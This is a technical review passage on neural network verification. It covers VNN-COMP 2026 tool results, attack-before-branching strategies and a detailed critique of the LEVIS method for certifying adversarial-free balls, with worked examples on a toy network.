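The yearly Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives the best picture of current practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, conclude that the best tools again combine bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound, as in 2025. Eleven teams entered 13 tools, up from eight teams the year before. The regular track had 3,373 instances, each a network with a property to prove or refute. The table gives the four best tools and a deliberately simple baseline, SuperSimple:

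| Tool | Main methods | Counterexamples | Proofs of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | bound propagation, branch and bound, MIP on smaller networks | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | bound propagation, branch and bound, MIP | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | geometric enclosures of neuron values, branch and bound | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | logical clause learning with bounds on neurons | 998 | 1,639 |
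| SuperSimple | PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, no branching | 1,007 | 544 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. It took part in fewer benchmarks and ran without a GPU, so a simple attack might have done even better with the same coverage. It also returned 14 incorrect results, compared with one for α,β-CROWN. Based on these counts, branch and bound seems to contribute far more to proving safety than to finding counterexamples, which would leave a better local solver limited room to improve the competition score.

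None of the 13 tool descriptions mentions a complementarity program, though the descriptions are short and may leave things out. SobolBox comes closest. It samples inputs and refines the promising ones with a local optimiser, but it treats the network as a black box and has no variables for the neurons. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the absence from the winner, α,β-CROWN, because team co-leader Huan Zhang and team member Duo Zhou are both E-Globe authors.

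The scoring may be part of the reason. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided instance earns none and a wrong answer loses 150. A tool earns no extra points for finding the lowest margin or narrowing the interval around $f^*$, the tasks where E-Globe's upper bounds should help most.

Many verifiers try a quick attack before branching. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* runs ten steps of PGD from one random input. *FocusBranch* (2026), which verifies networks against changes to a small number of pixels, also runs separate attack tools first. It bounds parts in large batches, level by level, which is efficient but slow to reach the deeper parts where a small integer program might find a counterexample.

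Zhang and colleagues described a similar problem in 2022. Verifiers usually split the part with the worst bound first, which makes the search tree wide and shallow, but a counterexample can be confirmed only once all the neuron states are fixed. BaB-Attack gets deeper into the tree sooner by splitting several neurons at once. It bounds all the resulting parts, randomly keeps a limited number, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and then runs small integer programs on the most promising ones. BaB-Attack thus uses bounds to guide its search for counterexamples, while E-Globe uses a local solution to guide the search for better lower bounds. According to *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang's slides for the 2022 paper, α,β-CROWN now includes BaB-Attack. A fair test of E-Globe's local solver would therefore compare it with both BaB-Attack and PGD.

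Much recent work focuses on the lower bound. For example, *CLIP-and-Verify* uses linear constraints to tighten the ranges of hidden neurons and to remove inputs that the verifier has already proved safe or that lie outside the current subproblem.

An entry based on complementarity constraints would also have to meet the 2026 rules for counterexamples. The organisers now check that the submitted input satisfies the original constraints with no tolerance, then run it through the network. An input from Ipopt that lies $10^{-8}$ outside the box would fail unless the tool clipped it to the box first. If the recomputed output misses the required condition by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count as evidence against another tool's proof of safety.

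One new benchmark would be a good test of better upper bounds. Its creator ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, and 2,994 remained undecided. The benchmark includes 18 of these, and a local solver could settle any that are unsafe.

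## Searching for the nearest adversarial input

The problems so far fix a radius and ask how low the margin can fall. We can also ask how far an input must move before the property fails. For a centre $c$, the smallest such distance is

$$r^* = \min_x \|x - c\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) \le 0.$$

A tie between two classes, where $f(x) = 0$, counts as adversarial here, so $r^*$ is the smallest radius at which the worst-case output reaches zero. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) points out that a global solver for the fixed-radius problem can therefore find $r^*$ by bisection.

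Chehade and colleagues use $r^*$ as the radius of a ball around $c$. Every input closer to $c$ than $r^*$ has a positive margin, so the interior of the ball contains no adversarial input. In *LEVIS*, they aim to map the region where a network behaves correctly, so that users don't have to guess a radius in advance.

An invented network with one input illustrates the method:

$$f(x) = 0.6 - 0.75\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

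The output is $0.6$ at $x = 0$ and falls to zero at $x = -0.3$ and $x = 0.8$. The adversarial input nearest to $c = 0$ is $-0.3$, so $r^* = 0.3$.

### Moving and combining balls

A ball around one input may cover little of the safe region, especially if the input lies close to the region's edge. LEVIS-α moves the centre to find a larger ball. It first finds the adversarial point $b$ nearest to the centre $c$, then the nearest one in the opposite direction. It repeats this along directions at right angles to the earlier ones until it has one pair of points for each of the $d$ input dimensions. It then takes the average of these points as the new centre, and repeats the process until the radius stops changing.

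On the invented network, LEVIS-α finds the ends of the safe interval, $-0.3$ and $0.8$, and moves the centre to their average, $0.25$. Both ends are then $0.55$ away, so the new ball fills the interval.

Chehade and colleagues state that for any bounded safe region the balls converge to one that touches the boundary in at least two places. Their proof in the appendix assumes that the region is convex, and they note there that two parts joined by a bottleneck can make the centre oscillate. The new centre can even be adversarial. Suppose the safe region is an L with two arms, each 2 wide and 11 long, and the centre is $(0,0)$, in the middle of the corner where they meet. In Euclidean distance, LEVIS-α could find $(-1,0)$, $(10,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(0,10)$. Their average, which becomes the new centre, is $(2.25, 2.25)$, outside both arms. A ball that touches the boundary in two places also isn't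 necessarily the largest, since a wedge-shaped region has room for bigger balls towards its wide end.

LEVIS-β keeps every ball it finds and takes their union. After each ball, it searches for an adversarial point in a chosen direction and places a candidate centre just inside the ball's surface. It then moves the candidate halfway towards that point, repeatedly if necessary, until it lies outside the union. On the invented network, the first ball has centre $0$ and radius $0.3$. Searching to the right gives a second ball with centre about $0.55$ and radius about $0.25$, and the two balls cover almost the whole safe interval.

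### The two-step solver

Both strategies solve the distance problem many times. For small networks, Chehade and colleagues solve it exactly as a MIP. For image classifiers, they use a faster method with two steps:

1. Ipopt solves the complementarity program, with the distance as the objective and $f(x) \le 0$ as a constraint.
2. Every neuron that is clearly active or inactive at Ipopt's solution is fixed in that state. Gurobi then solves an integer program with binary variables only for the biactive neurons, whose inputs are approximately zero.

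The second step finds the best input for any combination of the biactive neurons' states, but it cannot change the state of any neuron that the first step fixed.

### Results on a small power grid

The first experiments use a standard test grid with nine nodes. A neural network receives the electricity demand at three of them and predicts the output of three generators. Chehade and colleagues trained it on 800 of 1,000 examples, which were made by varying each demand by up to 10% and solving a linearised power-flow problem. An input is safe if every predicted output is within its generator's limits.

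They compared the radius of a single ball with a lower bound based on the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change:

| Norm | Lipschitz radius | *LEVIS* radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 4.52 | 16.24 | 3.59 |
| $\ell_1$ | 4.80 | 47.28 | 9.85 |
| $\ell_2$ | 12.88 | 28.12 | 2.18 |

A larger radius is an improvement only if it is correct. According to the experimental settings, Gurobi solved these small problems as MIPs, which would make the radii exact, but according to the description of this comparison, the method solved the nonlinear program.

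The radii are consistent with one another. With three inputs, the true $\ell_2$ distance can be at most $\sqrt3$ times the $\ell_\infty$ distance, or 28.13, and the reported value is 28.12. But if all three radii come from the same network, they contradict the paper's statement that the $\ell_\infty$ ball has the largest volume. That ball is a cube, and its volume would be about 34,000, compared with 93,000 for the $\ell_2$ sphere and 141,000 for the $\ell_1$ octahedron.

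The $\ell_\infty$ ball also extends beyond the training data. It allows any demand to change by up to 16.24 megawatts, while the largest change during training was 12.5. Within the ball, the predictions stay inside the generators' limits, but they may still be poor solutions to the power-flow problem.

Moving the centre with LEVIS-α gave radii 3 to 9 times larger than those of the fixed-centre and Lipschitz methods. LEVIS-β collected 52 balls with radii from 0.10 to 23.58 and a median of 0.42. The smaller balls were mostly near the edge of the safe region. Chehade and colleagues don't report how much of the region the balls together cover.

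Exact search was already practical for networks of this size. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, solved the same distance problem for a network that classifies the state of a nine-node grid as safe or unsafe. The network had four inputs and three hidden layers of 50 neurons. Gurobi took 5.5 seconds on average to find the exact radius. Retraining the network with 80% of its weights set to zero cut this to 0.3 seconds and lowered test accuracy from 98.3% to 97.8%.

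### Results on images

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Chehade and colleagues compared the two-step solver with a MIP that used neuron bounds from CROWN:

| Dataset | MIP time (s) | Two-step time (s) | Speedup | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.48 | 1.34 | 7.82 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.47 | 5.96 | 2.93 | 0.0009 |

The paper's conclusion claims a speedup of up to six times and a worst-case gap below 0.004, which do not quite match these figures. The gap is the larger of only two measurements, so it does not bound the error on other networks or images. The paper doesn't state how many images the times cover, and for the largest ball it mentions only the first image in the test set.

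The networks were small. The paper gives their size as 894 neurons, but for MNIST this number includes 784 inputs and 10 outputs, so there are only 100 hidden neurons, in two layers of 50. The figure cannot include the CIFAR-10 network's inputs, because there are 3,072 of them.

It is also unclear what the gap measures. In the MNIST example, the network mistakes a 7 for a 3 after a small change, and the nearest adversarial input was 0.1 away. An absolute gap of 0.004 would be 4% of that distance, and a relative gap of 0.004 would be 0.4%. If the gap is the difference from the exact minimum, the ball was too large in either case and contained an adversarial input near its surface. That would contradict the paper's description of its balls as "exactly verified and adversarial-free".

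The two-step solver saves nine seconds per search on MNIST compared with the MIP, which matters when there are many searches. One round of LEVIS-α on 784 pixels needs 1,568 searches. If each took as long as the searches in the table, a round would take about 35 minutes with the two-step solver and 4.6 hours with the MIP. Chehade and colleagues report results for LEVIS-α only on the power grid, where a round needs six searches.

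On MNIST they ran LEVIS-β instead, varying the search directions, starting points and random seeds. Most of the balls had radii below 0.07. A two-dimensional plot of the centres shows four clusters, one for each search direction. They take this as a sign of regularity in the safe region, but the clusters could just as well come from the choice of four directions.

### When the radius is too large

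In the distance problem, a local solution gives an upper bound on $r^*$. A ball is free of adversarial inputs only if its radius is at most $r^*$, so the more the local solver overestimates $r^*$, the less reliable its result is as a safe radius.

Suppose Ipopt starts at $x = 1$ on the invented network, where the output is $-0.15$. It can reduce the distance by moving left to $0.8$, where the output is zero. Any small step further left makes the output positive, which the constraint forbids, so $0.8$ is a local minimum. The inputs to the first and second neurons there are $0.8$ and $-0.8$, so neither neuron is biactive and the second step has no binary variables. Gurobi solves the problem with the first neuron active and the second inactive, and returns $0.8$ again.

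The method would therefore report a safe ball from $-0.8$ to $0.8$, but 31% of that ball, from $-0.8$ to $-0.3$, is adversarial. At $-0.5$, for example, the output is $-0.4$. LEVIS-α would find the point at $-0.3$ when it searched in the opposite direction. But the algorithm, as first published, takes the radius only from the initial search, so it would not correct the first ball. Any directional search that finds a closer adversarial point shows that the radius is too large, and comparing the two distances takes no extra solving. But with hundreds of inputs, these searches cover very few of the possible directions.

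The error can occur even when local solutions are good. In the distance experiment by Yang and colleagues, Ipopt came close to the minimum distance on the smaller networks but seldom reached it. Most balls with a radius equal to the distance Ipopt found would therefore have contained a closer image of the kind they were looking for.

For an attack, the answer of $0.8$ is still useful. A forward pass confirms that the input is adversarial, so its distance is a valid upper bound on $r^*$, even though a better attack would find $-0.3$. However, the claim that no adversarial input lies within $0.8$ is false if a closer one exists.

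Shrinking the ball by a fixed safety factor would not solve this in general. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest $\ell_1$ distance within a factor of $0.99 \ln n$ for every network with $n$ neurons. If a polynomial-time local solver always came within that factor, dividing its answer by the factor would give a safe radius within the same factor of the true distance, which their result rules out.

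### The condition for a correct ball

Chehade and colleagues guarantee a global optimum only if the neurons fixed in the second step keep their states throughout the ball. Any closer adversarial input would then also satisfy the second step's constraints, so Gurobi would find it. The condition fails on the invented network because both neurons switch at $x = 0$.

If there are no biactive neurons, the condition requires the whole network to be affine on the ball. This is demanding when there are many inputs. A first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and input $z(c)$ at the centre keeps its state throughout an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $r$ only if

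$$|z(c)| \ge r\,\|w\|_1.$$

With 784 weights averaging 0.03 in absolute value and a radius of 0.1, $z(c)$ would have to be at least 2.35 in absolute value. Li and colleagues found far more unstable neurons than biactive ones on CIFAR-10, which suggests that bounds will often fail to establish the condition, although Li and colleagues were minimising the margin in a fixed box. *LEVIS* does not report how often the condition held in its experiments.

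Running a few inputs from the ball through the network can disprove the condition, because it fails if even one fixed neuron changes state. To prove it, we can compute bounds on each neuron over the ball, as Weng and colleagues do, and check that every unstable neuron is biactive and already has a binary variable.

Another test uses the linear region that contains the centre. Let $d_D$ be the distance from the centre to where that region's affine function would reach zero, and let $d_B$ be the distance to the region's nearest edge. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that $r^* = d_D$ whenever $d_D \le d_B$. With a centre at $0.5$ on the invented network, $d_D = 0.3$ and $d_B = 0.5$, so the radius of $0.3$ is correct. With a centre at $0.1$, $d_D = 0.7$ but $d_B = 0.1$, so the test cannot confirm $0.7$, and the true distance is $0.4$. A radius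 of $0.1$ is still safe because any adversarial input outside the region must be at least that far away, as *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) shows for Euclidean distance.

A certified lower bound on the margin over the ball can also prove a radius safe without fixing any states, but that radius is usually smaller than the exact distance to the nearest adversarial input. On small networks, the radii Weng and colleagues certified were a third to a half of the exact distance, and their method was over 10,000 times faster than the exact method.

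If some unstable neurons are not biactive, we can give them binary variables too and search the ball again. This makes the second step exact if the bounds are valid and Gurobi finishes. On the invented network, both neurons would get a binary variable and Gurobi would find $-0.3$. The extra variables would reduce or eliminate the speedup, but Ipopt's answer would still help by shrinking the ball, which usually leaves fewer unstable neurons.
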